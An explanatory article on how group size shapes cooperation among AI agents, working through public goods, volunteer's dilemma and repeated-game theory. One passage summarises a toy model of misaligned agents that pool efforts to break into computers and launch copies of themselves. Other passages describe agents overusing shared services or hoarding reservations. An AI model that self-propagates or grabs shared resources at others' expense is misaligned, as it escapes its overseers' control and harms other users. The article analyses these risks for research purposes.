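# How cooperation among AI agents changes as their numbers grow

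## What it means for a group to grow

AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions for someone, such as booking, buying, searching the web, and writing and running code. As people and firms use more agents, more of them share the same networks, markets and online services, and what one agent takes affects what is left for the rest. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long studied such situations among people and animals, and they still disagree about whether cooperation gets harder as a group grows, a question that now also applies to AI agents.

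*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to the same online service, which limits how many requests it will handle in a given time. An assistant finishes its user's job sooner by sending requests as fast as it can, but if too many assistants do this, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants do not know who the others are and have no channel for agreeing on fair use. Requests also go out too quickly and too often for users to approve each one, so users control only the general instruction.

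We can't tell from the number alone whether sixty-four assistants sharing a service will find it harder to limit their use than four would. It also matters whether the provider added capacity along with the users, whether the sixty-four assistants work for sixty-four people or for one company, and whether anyone keeps a log of who sends what.

These details mattered little in practice while few agents interacted. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers were still testing their systems in isolation, although those systems would soon interact. They noted that software is easy to copy, so one expensive training run can supply millions of agents. An agent that serves its user faithfully can still conflict with others if their users want different things. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) likewise argues that safety research should turn from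 the single model to populations of interacting agents.

Agents are already deployed in much larger groups than they are tested in. About 10,000 agents ran at once in the group that solved the problem in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) compare this with OpenAI's published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks, which stop at 16 agents. They worry about agents that cooperate too well, and they model a population of misaligned agents that pool their efforts to break into computers and launch more agents there. With the values they chose for illustration, a population of 16 shrinks while one above about 463 grows, even though the individual agents are no more capable. This is a toy model, and it concerns what cooperating agents could achieve, not whether agents will cooperate. But if behaviour can change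 that much with numbers, tests on a handful of agents are weak evidence of how thousands will behave.

### Dilemmas, thresholds and conventions

The shared service creates a social dilemma, a situation in which each member gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. The service is a common-pool resource, meaning that anyone can draw on it and each use depletes it, so the assistants cooperate by limiting their use. Fisheries and pastures are the textbook examples. Hammond and colleagues give the newer example of restaurant tables, where an assistant reserves one at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest.

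A public good, such as policing, is a benefit open to every member of a group whether or not that member helped to provide it. For AI assistants, an example might be a free list of fraudulent websites that any agent can add to. The usual trouble with public goods is free riding, which means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* counts restraint in using a commons as a contribution too, since it helps to keep the resource going. The entry adds that there is no free riding if nobody contributes, because there is no benefit to take. The number of free riders is therefore a poor measure of how badly a group is doing.

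In a threshold game, the group benefits only if enough members contribute. Willis and colleagues use a version in which every member receives two units if at least half the group gives up one unit each. If a member expects the others to fall exactly one contributor short, it does better to contribute, because it gives up one unit and receives two. Otherwise it does better to keep its unit. The game therefore has more than one equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no member can gain by changing only its own choice. Either nobody contributes or exactly half the group does. Some authors would not call this a social dilemma. The definition in *Translucent Players* (2016), for instance, requires a single equilibrium.

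In a coordination game, everyone gains by making the same choice and nobody gains by deviating alone, as with driving on the left or on the right. Agents can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the model GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian practice. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Failures like these come from a lack of shared information, so when agents do reach a common convention, we learn little about whether they would hold back if doing so meant giving up a gain.

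### The payoff from contributing

Most experiments on public goods use one linear formula. Each of N members receives an endowment, puts some of it into a common pot and keeps the rest:

payoff = (endowment − own contribution) + MPCR × total contributions

The marginal per capita return (MPCR) is what a member personally gets back from contributing one unit. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) define it in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* as the ratio of benefit to cost when a person moves one token from a private account to the group's account.

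The game is a social dilemma when the MPCR is between 1/N and 1. A member who contributes a unit gets back only the MPCR, which is less than 1, so they always do better by keeping the unit. But the group as a whole gains from the contribution, because all N members receive the MPCR and N × MPCR is more than 1. For example, suppose four members have ten units each and the MPCR is 0.5. If all keep everything, each ends with 10. If all contribute everything, the pot holds 40 and each ends with 20. If one member keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that member ends with 10 + 15 = 25 and the other three end with 15 each.

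### Two ways of adding members

When the group grows from 4 to 64 members, the formula needs a new value for the MPCR, and researchers have chosen it in two quite different ways.

One way is to fix the multiplier, for example by doubling whatever is in the pot and dividing the result equally. The MPCR is then 2/N, which shrinks as members join. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas* (2016) describes a fixed multiplier as the traditional form of the game, and Willis and colleagues use it with a multiplier of 2. The other way is to fix the MPCR, so that each newcomer benefits from the good without reducing anyone else's share. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014) does this in its public goods game, as do Isaac and colleagues in their main comparisons.

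| Group size (N) | Multiplier fixed at 2: own return on one unit | Multiplier fixed at 2: group's return | MPCR fixed at 0.3: own return on one unit | MPCR fixed at 0.3: group's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 64 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.3 | 19.2 |

With the fixed multiplier, the personal cost of contributing one unit rises from 0.5 to 0.97 while the benefit to the group stays at 2. With the fixed MPCR, the personal cost stays at 0.7 while the benefit to the group rises sixteenfold. A purely selfish member would contribute nothing in any of these six cases. As the group grows, a member who cares even a little about the others has much more reason to contribute if the MPCR is fixed, and somewhat less if the multiplier is fixed.

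The two versions also differ in how many members must contribute before contributors do better than they would if everyone free rode. If some members contribute everything and the rest nothing, each contributor gets back the MPCR times the number of contributors for every unit they give, so contributors come out ahead once that product exceeds 1. With the MPCR fixed at 0.3, this takes four contributors at any group size, which is everyone in a group of four but only one in sixteen members of a group of 64. With the multiplier fixed at 2, contributors only break even when they make up half the group, so coming out ahead takes more than 2 contributors in a group of four and more than 32 in a group of 64.

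Growth can create the dilemma. At a fixed MPCR of 0.3, three members together get back only 0.9 from each unit contributed, so contributing loses the group money, and the dilemma starts at four members. If the multiplier is instead fixed at 2, a lone agent doubles whatever it contributes. With two agents, each unit an agent contributes returns exactly one unit to that agent, and with three or more, agents earn more by free riding.

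Whether to hold the MPCR or the multiplier fixed depends on the good. The list of fraudulent websites is close to the fixed MPCR, since one more reader takes nothing away from the others. A reward of fixed size that the group must split is closer to the fixed multiplier. Isaac and colleagues use "pure numbers" for the effect of raising N at a constant MPCR, and crowding for a fall in the MPCR as members join. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had already found that larger groups did worse when the marginal return fell with size. Willis and colleagues' comparison of groups of 4 and 64 agents in a public goods game cannot separate the two effects, because N and the MPCR both change.

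Group size affects other games differently. Barcelo and Capraro also study a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which a member pays 10 cents to create a benefit of 30 cents, split equally among the others. A single other player would receive all 30 cents, while ten would receive 3 cents each. At any group size, cooperators get nothing back from their own contribution, and full cooperation is worth the same to each member. But in a larger group, more people must cooperate before anyone receives the full benefit. In their follow-up paper, *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015), they consider returns that rise with the early contributions and then level off as output approaches a limit. This probably describes many real projects better than linear returns do.

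A common-pool resource may or may not grow with the group that shares it. Willis and colleagues give their simulated resource a capacity of four units per member, so a full stock always provides the same amount per member. An online service with a fixed limit on requests leaves less for each user as more join. Sixty-four assistants on a service built for four face scarcity even if they all behave well, so the resulting delays should not be attributed to a failure to cooperate.

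### Whom to count

Group size, written N, is the number of agents whose payoffs depend on one another in the same game. Population size is the number of agents from whom partners or groups are drawn. In one part of their study, Willis and colleagues keep the population at 512 and sort it at random into groups of 4 or 64. If groups instead stay at four while the population grows, the MPCR does not change, but agents meet each other again less often. With random groups of four, the chance that a particular agent is in one's next group is 20 percent in a population of 16 and about 0.6 percent in a population of 512. A large number of users does not by itself make a large group. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that commercial chatbots serve billions of people without forming lasting relationships or influencing one another.

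The number of agents can also differ greatly from the number of interests. Hammond and colleagues call the person, group or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts its principal. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem had one principal, OpenAI. They sent 2.7 million messages and cooperated on a large scale in the everyday sense, but no agent had a user of its own whose interests conflicted with the common task. Lee and colleagues do not count a coding system made up of a planner, an executor and a reviewer as a society, because its parts have different jobs but no separate objectives, and they would exclude the Navier–Stokes system for the same reason. Crawley and Tanaka similarly count a controller and its subagents as one unit if they act as one system.

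An agent's incentive to contribute can depend on whether other agents in the group serve the same user or firm. In a group of 64 agents with a fixed multiplier of 2, each contributed unit returns 0.031 to every agent. If each agent serves a different user, each user receives 0.031. If four firms run sixteen agents each, each firm receives 0.5. As long as the agents pursue their firm's total rather than their own scores, the firms face the same incentives as a group of four.

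Many agents may also run on only a few underlying models. Hammond and colleagues expect this to continue, because only well-funded developers can afford to train the most advanced ones. Sixty-four assistants serving sixty-four users might then make decisions in only two or three different ways. They would tend to make the same mistakes, and a disposition to grab requests would appear in most of the group at once. Similarity could also help agents cooperate. Hammond and colleagues report that some decision theorists think an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate because the copy will probably choose the same way. This argument is contested, and it does not apply to most experiments on human groups, whose members think separately.

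### What else changes with size

Larger groups are usually harder to watch. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each easily knows the other's mind, while a thousand people cannot. If every member watches every other, the work grows much faster than the group, since four members form 6 pairs and 64 members form 2,016. Monitoring capacity, the amount of information about individual conduct that a group obtains in each period, may not keep up. The damage that one member does also becomes harder to notice. Under the rules that Willis and colleagues use for their common-pool resource, one overuser in a group of four reduces a full stock to 84 percent of capacity by the next round. In a group of 64, one overuser reduces it to 99 percent, and the members see only how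 many cooperated. Group interactions "blur the trails of those who defect", according to *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011). Software may reduce the problem, since an operator who logs every request can count them for 64 agents about as easily as for four.

Anonymity, the condition in which nobody can tie an act to a lasting identity, is separate from size. Two strangers who meet once are anonymous to each other, while the members of a large professional body with a public register are not. Keeping records doesn't always remove anonymity, since a service's operator may log every request and still not know that today's heavy user is yesterday's under a new account. Because AI agents are easy to copy, new identities will probably be easy to get unless someone makes them hard to get, and a growing population makes it easier to go unnoticed. Experiments can vary size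 and anonymity independently, but in the field the two tend to occur together, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one to the other.

The formula above gives every member the same endowment and the same return, but real groups are seldom so uniform. Members have heterogeneous stakes when they differ in what they gain from cooperation or give up for it. A bigger group is more likely to include someone with a very large stake. If that member's own return on each unit it contributes exceeds 1, it will provide some of the good alone, even if the rest free ride. The economist Mancur Olson allowed for this in his 1965 argument that large groups tend to fail. Unequal resources can also work against the group. Lee and colleagues warn that agents of well-resourced users could take most of the scarce appointment slots or bidding opportunities. The effect of adding sixty members therefore depends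 on whether they have tiny stakes or carry as much weight as the existing members.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theorists can change one quantity at a time and work out what follows, but only for agents that behave as the model assumes. Laboratory experiments test those assumptions on people while controlling the MPCR, but large groups are expensive and awkward to run. Isaac and colleagues reached 100 members partly by paying students in course credit and spreading the rounds over days. Field studies deal with real fisheries and real money, but Isaac and colleagues complain that researchers in the field cannot fix the conditions or directly observe what people want. Experiments on AI agents make groups of hundreds affordable and let the experimenter decide exactly what each agent sees, but the results may depend on the model and on a word or two in the instructions. Records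 of agents already in use avoid the artificial setting, but researchers have to guess who the principals are and what they told their agents to do.

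## Theory: the incentive to contribute and unequal stakes

Much of the theory about group size is a reply to *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965). Olson argued that large groups usually fail to provide themselves with public goods, even when all the members want the good and agree on how to get it, because whoever acts bears the burden and receives only part of the benefit. Many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, much as one person acts on a personal interest. Olson's plainest example was the state, which can appeal to patriotism and a common culture but still has to collect taxes by compulsion.

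### Olson's argument

Suppose a good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. The member gains F × V, so it is worth paying the full cost alone if F is greater than C/V. If the good costs 100 and is worth 500 in total, a member needs a share of more than one fifth. In a group of four equal members, each gains 125, so any of them would pay. In a group of ten, each gains only 50, so none would pay, although the group would be 400 better off with the good.

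Even a member who does pay will buy too little. A member that gets a quarter of the benefit stops buying once another unit is worth less to the group than four times its cost. The others can use what it has bought, so they have little reason to add more. As shares shrink, the group falls further short of the best amount.

Members of a large group also stop noticing what any one of them does. If ten organisations split the bill for a service and one stops paying, the other nine each pay about 11 percent more and may leave too. The tenth can foresee this, so it may keep paying. If ten thousand organisations split the bill, nobody would notice one leaving, so the others would not react. Olson defined "noticeable" by the information that members actually have, and he accepted that publishing who had paid could help a group.

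The cost of organising also rises. Members have to communicate, bargain over who pays what, and perhaps hire staff. The cost per member may fall as the group grows, but someone has to cover a larger total before the group gets anything.

Olson classified groups by these incentives, not strictly by headcount. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone, so the group will probably get it. In an intermediate group, no member would provide the good alone, but members notice whether others contribute, and the group may or may not get it. A latent group is so large that nobody notices a single contribution. Olson expected latent groups to provide nothing without selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive or penalties that only non-contributors suffer. The reward or penalty must outweigh what the member would have to contribute.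 For example, an online service could give faster responses to agents that keep their requests within a limit.

In the example of four and ten members, the total value stayed at 500, so each member's gain shrank as the group grew. If each member instead gains 125 regardless of the group's size, any one of them would pay 100 for the good in a group of four or of four million. Olson acknowledged this in a footnote but thought such cases trivial in practice, because the goods that large groups want normally cost far more than any one member would gain. That is an assumption about which goods large groups want, and it doesn't follow from the logic of free riding. Several of his critics attacked it. Olson added that the group would still get far too little of the good, since the best amount rises with every newcomer while the original provider has no reason to buy more.

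### What the critics changed

Olson distinguished between exclusive and inclusive goods, which economists more often call rival and non-rival. When firms hold back output to keep prices up, the benefit is exclusive because any sale one firm makes is a sale the others lose, so they want as few firms in the market as possible. A change in the law that helps every firm in an industry is inclusive, because newcomers can benefit without taking much from anyone.

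*Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (Chamberlin, 1974) keeps most of Olson's framework but changes how members respond to one another. Olson in effect assumed that a member provides one unit less for each extra unit others provide. Chamberlin adds an income effect, in which a member who gets some of the good free has more left to spend and will probably spend some of the savings on the same good. Rival goods also have a congestion effect, since more members leave less for each. Chamberlin concludes that the total amount provided rises with group size for inclusive (non-rival) goods and falls for exclusive (rival) ones.

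The total can rise only slightly as the group grows. Suppose an agent alone would provide 10 units, and provides 0.8 units fewer for every unit the others provide. Two such agents provide 5.6 units each and 11.1 in total. Ten provide 1.2 each and 12.2 in total, and no number of agents gets the total above 12.5. The total hardly changes while the number of agents who could benefit keeps rising. So Chamberlin's result overturns Olson's claim that larger groups get less of a non-rival good, but not the claim that they fall further short of the amount that would be best for them.

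*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) focuses on cost. A bridge costs the same however many people cross it, and a campaign for a tax exemption costs the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. Economists call this jointness of supply. Where cost rises in proportion to the number of users, Oliver and Marwell agree with Olson. They imagine a university department whose members must share all computer terminals. A $500 terminal gives its buyer a tenth of full access in a department of ten and a hundredth in a department of a hundred, so buying one is worthwhile only if the buyer values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or $50,000 in the large one. They had to invent the sharing rule because it is usually easy to exclude non-payers from goods of this kind.

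If a good costs the same however many people use it, they argue, the effect of group size reverses. A member deciding whether to pay for the good can ignore how many others will use it, and a larger group has more people who might pay. When the power fails, the electricity company gets more calls from a large neighbourhood than from a small one, even though a smaller proportion of its residents may call. Group size makes no difference, however, if the good is so expensive that nobody in the group could or would pay for it.

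Oliver and Marwell also point to a 1969 study in which the number of students was the only significant predictor of demonstrations on American campuses. This fits their argument, but it is evidence about how often demonstrations happen, not how willing each student is to join one. A university with ten times the students could hold more demonstrations even if a smaller share of them took part.

Esteban and Ray (2001) showed in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* that large groups can do better even when members have to divide the prize. In their model, several groups compete, as lobbies do, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of all the groups' combined effort. They assume that each extra hour or dollar costs a member more than the one before. Suppose a group doubles in size and each member's share of the prize halves. If marginal cost is constant, the incentive to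 contribute collapses, as Olson expected. If marginal cost rises in proportion to effort, each member halves their effort and the group's total stays the same, leaving aside how rivals react. If marginal cost rises with the square of effort, each member cuts back by only 29 percent and the group's total rises by 41 percent.

Whether larger groups win more often depends in general on the elasticity of marginal cost, which is the percentage by which marginal cost rises when effort rises by one percent. If it is above 1, larger groups win more often whatever the prize. If it is below 1, they still do so if enough of the prize is non-rival, and almost any non-rival part is enough once the group is very large. But when the prize is entirely rival, Esteban and Ray find that each member of a larger group ends up with less, even if the group wins more often.

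Their assumption fits people better than software. A person who gives up one evening for a cause finds the next harder to spare. But an owner who buys computing power for an agent at a posted price may pay about as much for the agent's thousandth request as for its first. If so, Olson's pessimism about rival prizes applies more to AI agents than to human volunteers, except when agents have nearly used up a fixed budget.

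None of these replies changes the result for the linear public goods game, where a selfish member gives nothing at any group size. The critics were writing about goods that at least some members have a reason to provide.

### When one volunteer is enough

Even a privileged group can fail to provide the good, because each member may wait for another to provide it. Olson considered this in a footnote and thought members would not keep making this mistake forever. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which such failures happen regularly without anyone making a mistake.

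Suppose N agents notice a fault in a service they all use, and one report is enough to get it repaired. A repair is worth b to each agent, and reporting reduces the reporter's payoff by c, which is less than b. The agents decide at the same time and cannot talk. An agent that reports gets b − c for certain, while one that does not report gets b unless no other agent reports.

If each agent holds back with probability q, holding back is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. In the equilibrium where all agents behave alike, this must equal b − c, since otherwise every agent would prefer the same option. It follows that

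q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

and the probability that nobody reports is

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

With a cost one fifth as large as the benefit, the figures are:

| Group size (N) | Chance that a given agent reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| no limit | tends to 0 | tends to 0.20 |

The failure rate rises from 4 to 17 percent as the group grows from two agents to ten, but by only about 3 more points however many agents are added after that. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) finds the same pattern for passers-by who could rescue an injured person, with the chance of rescue levelling off at one minus the ratio of cost to benefit. In experiments on people, individuals volunteer less as the group grows, but the chance that somebody volunteers typically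 does not fall, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025).

Each agent is no worse off in the larger group. It still expects b − c, because it bears the cost less often, which offsets the extra failures. But the missed opportunity grows, since if one agent always reported, the other 63 would each get the full b.

The game also has N equilibria in which one particular agent reports and the rest do not. These are better for the group, but the agents need a way to pick the reporter. A rule such as "the agent with the lowest identification number reports" would work at any size if the agents keep their numbers and all know the rule. Identical copies with nothing to tell them apart can only use the randomising equilibrium. *The volunteers dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* finds that larger groups still fail more often even when the members have a stake in one another's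 success, as close relatives do in biological models.

Many tasks need more than one contributor. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) analysed a game in which a group succeeds only if a fixed number of members contribute, and contributors get no refund if it fails. In the best outcome a group can reach when all members follow the same strategy, each member's chance of contributing falls as the group grows, and so do the chance of success and the average payoff. If the cost of contributing is low enough, the chance of success levels off above zero, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Otherwise cooperation collapses at a particular group size. For example, when six contributors are needed and the cost is one fifth of the benefit, a group of seven succeeds about 97 percent of the time and a group of 22 a little under half the time, but a group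 of 23 cannot sustain any contributions.

If the number of contributors required grows in proportion to the group, cooperation always collapses at some finite size. In the threshold game that Willis and colleagues gave to AI agents, half the group must contribute, and each contributor gives up half of what success is worth. A member therefore has reason to contribute only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that its contribution decides the outcome. If four members all contribute with the same probability, that chance is never above 44 percent. So even a group of four cannot sustain cooperation unless its members sort themselves into contributors and free riders.

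These models assume that all members have the same costs and benefits and that everyone knows them. Nöldeke and Peña cite a 2002 version of the volunteer's dilemma by Johnson in which members differ and know only their own costs and benefits. In that version, a larger group can be more or less likely to succeed, and average payoffs rise with size. For repeated play, Wang and Zudenkova (2014) find in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* that growth can encourage cooperation in small groups and discourage it in large ones.

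### How cooperation spreads by copying

Agents can reach an equilibrium without calculating it. They or the people who configure them may copy whatever has worked better. Evolutionary game theorists describe this process with replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average. The population stops changing at a rest point, where cooperating and defecting earn the same. A rest point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

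Take a task that needs two contributors, with a cost of one fifth of the benefit, and a large population that keeps forming random groups. When cooperators are rare, a contributor is usually the only one in its group and wastes its effort. When they are common, one more makes no difference. Contributing pays only in between. The lower rest point is therefore a tipping point, below which cooperation dies out, and the upper one is where it settles if it takes hold. Nöldeke and Peña's equilibrium condition gives these values:

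| Group size | Share of cooperators at the tipping point | Share at which cooperation settles | Chance of success once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.9% | 69% | 91% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 27% | 79% |
| 64 | 0.4% | 4% | 73% |

Both shares fall as groups get larger. Nöldeke and Peña report that their earlier joint work found the same fall in the share of cooperators across a large class of such games. A lower settling point means less cooperation once it is established, but a lower tipping point makes cooperation easier to start. It widens the cooperative outcome's basin of attraction, the range of starting points that lead to that outcome.

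If one percent of a population cooperates at first, cooperation dies out in groups of four. In groups of 64, it spreads until 4 percent contribute, which is enough to complete the task 73 percent of the time. Where cooperation survives, the share of contributors is still much lower in larger groups, so counting cooperators alone would make larger groups look much less cooperative. The effect of group size here depends on the initial share of cooperators and on the task still needing only two contributors in a group of 64.

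### Unequal stakes

Olson thought that inequality made collective action more likely. Suppose ten firms could use a shared list of fraudulent websites that costs 100 a month to maintain. If each firm gains 33 from the list, it is worth 330 in total, but no firm will pay for it alone. If instead one firm gains 150 and the other nine gain 20 each, the total is the same, but the large firm will pay the 100 because it still comes out 50 ahead. The others then get the list free.

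Olson called this a tendency for the great to be exploited by the small, though he regretted the moral overtones of "exploited". The large firm gains from the list, but it bears the whole cost for 45 percent of the benefit. It is also in a weak bargaining position, because the small firms know that it would lose the most if it carried out a threat to drop the list. Olson suggested that this might explain why large countries bear disproportionate shares of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. The list will also be less thorough than the ten firms together would want, since the large firm has no reason to pay for an improvement unless the group gains at least 2.2 times its cost.

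A larger group is more likely to include a member who is able and willing to pay the whole cost alone. Oliver and Marwell give the example of connecting a university's computers to an early international network, where one user has to pay the whole fee. They suppose that one user in a hundred has enough money and interest to do so. If these users are spread at random, the chance that a site with n users has at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^n. This is about 10 percent with ten users, 63 percent with a hundred, and practically 100 percent with a thousand. For groups of 4 and 64, the chances are 4 and 47 percent.

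A group with such a member may still not get the good. A site with a thousand users has on average ten who would provide it alone, and each may wait for the other nine. If their cost is one fifth of their benefit and they cannot coordinate, all ten wait 17 percent of the time in the volunteer's dilemma. The calculated chance of having such a member also assumes independent draws. If willingness to provide the good depends on the underlying AI model, and all 64 agents run on the same model, there is in effect one draw instead of 64.

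Often no single member can pay for a good, but a few can do so together. Oliver and Marwell call the smallest set of contributors who can provide the good a critical mass, and they found that it can shrink as the group grows. In their example, a software package costs $125 and users would give $5 on average. If all users are alike, it takes 25 contributors at any group size. If a minority would give much more than the average, it takes 15 contributors in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000, because a larger group has more people willing to give large amounts. Those seven can provide the software only if it still costs $125 and they can find each other among the 10,000. Oliver and Marwell think such people often can, because wealthy people tend to know other wealthy people and activists join the same organisations.

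What a critical mass achieves depends on how much each successive contribution adds to the good. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira argue in *A Theory of the Critical Mass* that when early contributions bring the largest returns, a few interested members usually provide some of the good while the rest do nothing. In other cases the critical mass makes the early contributions, which bring little return, and many others then find it worthwhile to join. A new standard for exchanging data between agents might work this way, because it would be nearly useless to the first adopters but valuable once many agents supported it.

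Unequal stakes can also reduce contributions. With diminishing returns, a group collects the most if its least interested members contribute first, while returns are still high enough to make contributing worthwhile for them. The more interested members then add their share. If the most interested member goes first, the others have no reason to follow. More interested members therefore have an incentive to wait or hide their interest, which the summary on Oliver's *Research* page describes as "strategic gaming".

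Suppose the list of fraudulent websites costs 200 instead of 100. The large firm gains 150, so it would now lose money by paying for the list alone, but the ten firms together would still be 130 better off with it. Dividing the cost equally would charge each firm 20, which is all a small firm gains. Dividing it by benefit would charge the large firm 91 and each small firm 12. The large firm could pay anything between 20 and 150 under an agreement that leaves nobody worse off, so the firms have a lot to argue about. Each small firm can also refuse to pay in the hope that the other eight will make up the difference.

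Bargaining is hardest when the group needs everyone. Olson pointed out that any member can then demand most of the gain in return for its consent, and all members are tempted to do so. He rejected the idea that a group could solve its problem by asking all members for pledges that bind only if everyone signs. Such pledges remove the temptation to free ride, but they let any member demand a larger share by refusing to sign.

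### If a few firms run most of the agents

None of these authors modelled firms that run many AI agents, so applying their results to such firms is inference. Suppose that in the earlier linear public goods game, with 64 agents and a multiplier of 2, one firm runs 40 of the agents and 24 users run one each. The firm receives 40 of the 64 shares, so it gets back 1.25 for each unit it contributes and gains by contributing even if nobody else does. In Olson's terms the group is privileged, because the firm's share of the benefit is greater than C/V, which is one half here.

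When the population grows from 64 agents to 100, whether the firm keeps contributing depends on who joins and whether they reduce existing members' benefits. If 36 single-agent users join and the multiplier stays at 2, the firm's return falls to 0.8 and it stops contributing. If the firm adds the 36 agents itself, its return rises to 1.52 and it keeps contributing. If newcomers take nothing away from existing members, as with a list that anyone can read, the firm's return stays at 1.25 and it keeps contributing.

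Three firms with 30 percent of the agents each would be an intermediate group. Each firm gets back 0.6 for every unit it contributes, so none would contribute alone. If two of them contribute equally, each gets back 1.2 for every unit it gives, and both come out ahead even if the third firm and all the small users free ride. Each firm would still prefer to be the one that stays out, but three firms can watch one another and negotiate much more easily than a hundred independent users can.

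A firm that runs many agents may contribute less than their number suggests. It may have told each agent to finish its own task as fast as possible, even if that harms the firm's other agents. A company that hosts agents for thousands of customers also has less reason to contribute than one that runs as many for itself, because most of the benefit goes to the customers. It might still contribute to protect its reputation, but the calculation above does not include that motive.

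A large firm can pay for a list of fraudulent websites whatever the small users do, but it is harder for the firm to protect a common-pool resource alone by limiting its own use. If the firm with 40 agents slows its requests to keep an online service from overloading, the 24 other users may speed up and take the capacity it has freed. Its restraint protects the service only if they cannot do this. Olson saw the same weakness in price-fixing agreements, where one firm that stays outside can expand until it has taken all the gains.

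## Theory: monitoring and anonymity in repeated dealings

Most of the models so far describe a single decision. Agents that share a service usually deal with each other again, so each can make its cooperation depend on what the others did before. Even a purely selfish agent may then do best by cooperating, if the others can detect when it defects and it cares enough about later rounds.

### How repetition sustains cooperation

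The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much later rounds matter to an agent. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ now, and the same payoff one round later is worth δ². An agent has a low δ if it is impatient or may soon leave. An agent that cares equally about all rounds but has a 2 percent chance of leaving after each one has a δ of 0.98 and will play 50 rounds on average.

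Suppose that all members of a group contribute until someone fails to, and after that nobody contributes again. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. A member that defects gains g in the current round and loses v, the value of cooperation, in every later one. Those losses are worth v × δ/(1 − δ) today, so defecting does not pay if

δ ≥ g/(g + v).

In the linear public goods game with contributions of one unit and a multiplier fixed at 2, v is 1 and g is 1 − 2/N. The δ that members need rises from 0.33 in a group of four to 0.49 in a group of 64 and never exceeds 0.5. With the MPCR fixed at 0.3, the δ they need falls from 0.78 to 0.04 between the same two group sizes, because cooperation is worth more to each member of the larger group. Wolitzky notes in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) that there is no obvious reason why larger groups should find cooperation harder if everyone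 sees what everyone does.

The folk theorem generalises this result. If players are patient enough and see each other's actions, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. But universal free riding is also an equilibrium of the repeated public goods game, so the theorem shows only that a group could cooperate. Members still have to expect cooperation from each other, and this may be harder in a large group. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) kept the minimum δ the same for all group sizes and found that people still cooperated less as the number of players rose.

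### A fixed number of checks

Members of a large group seldom see everything. Suppose that the operator of an online service can check K of its N users in each round and picks them at random. An agent gains g by overusing the service and pays a penalty L if the operator checks it. Overuse does not pay if

(K/N) × L ≥ g.

With g = 1, L = 50 and K = 10, the expected penalty is 7.8 when there are 64 users and exactly 1 when there are 500. Above 500 users, the gain from overuse exceeds the expected penalty, although the rules and the agents are the same. With 10,000 users, the operator would need 200 checks a round or a penalty of 1,000 to bring the expected penalty back to 1.

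A group may not be able to raise the penalty that far. If it has no fines or courts, the worst it can do to an agent is exclude it from all future benefits. If those benefits are worth 1 per round and δ is 0.98, the agent loses 49. Deterrence therefore depends on the number of checks per member, K/N, and on the length of the future, about 1/(1 − δ) rounds. It fails when (1 − δ)N/K gets too large.

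### How much information a large group needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky show in *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2026) that a similar ratio applies to every method of monitoring. They begin with a group that sees only one public signal per round, an alarm that sounds if anybody defects. This one bit of information per round is enough for a grim trigger to work in a group of any size.

This changes once agents make mistakes. Suppose that each agent defects by accident in 1 percent of rounds, independently of the others. If nobody defects on purpose, the alarm does not sound in 96 percent of rounds in a group of four, in 53 percent in a group of 64, and in fewer than 1 percent in a group of 500. In the largest group, the alarm barely deters deliberate defection, because it would nearly always have sounded anyway. The group could do better with an alarm that sounds only above a certain number of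 defections. But even with the best threshold, the chance that one agent changes the signal shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

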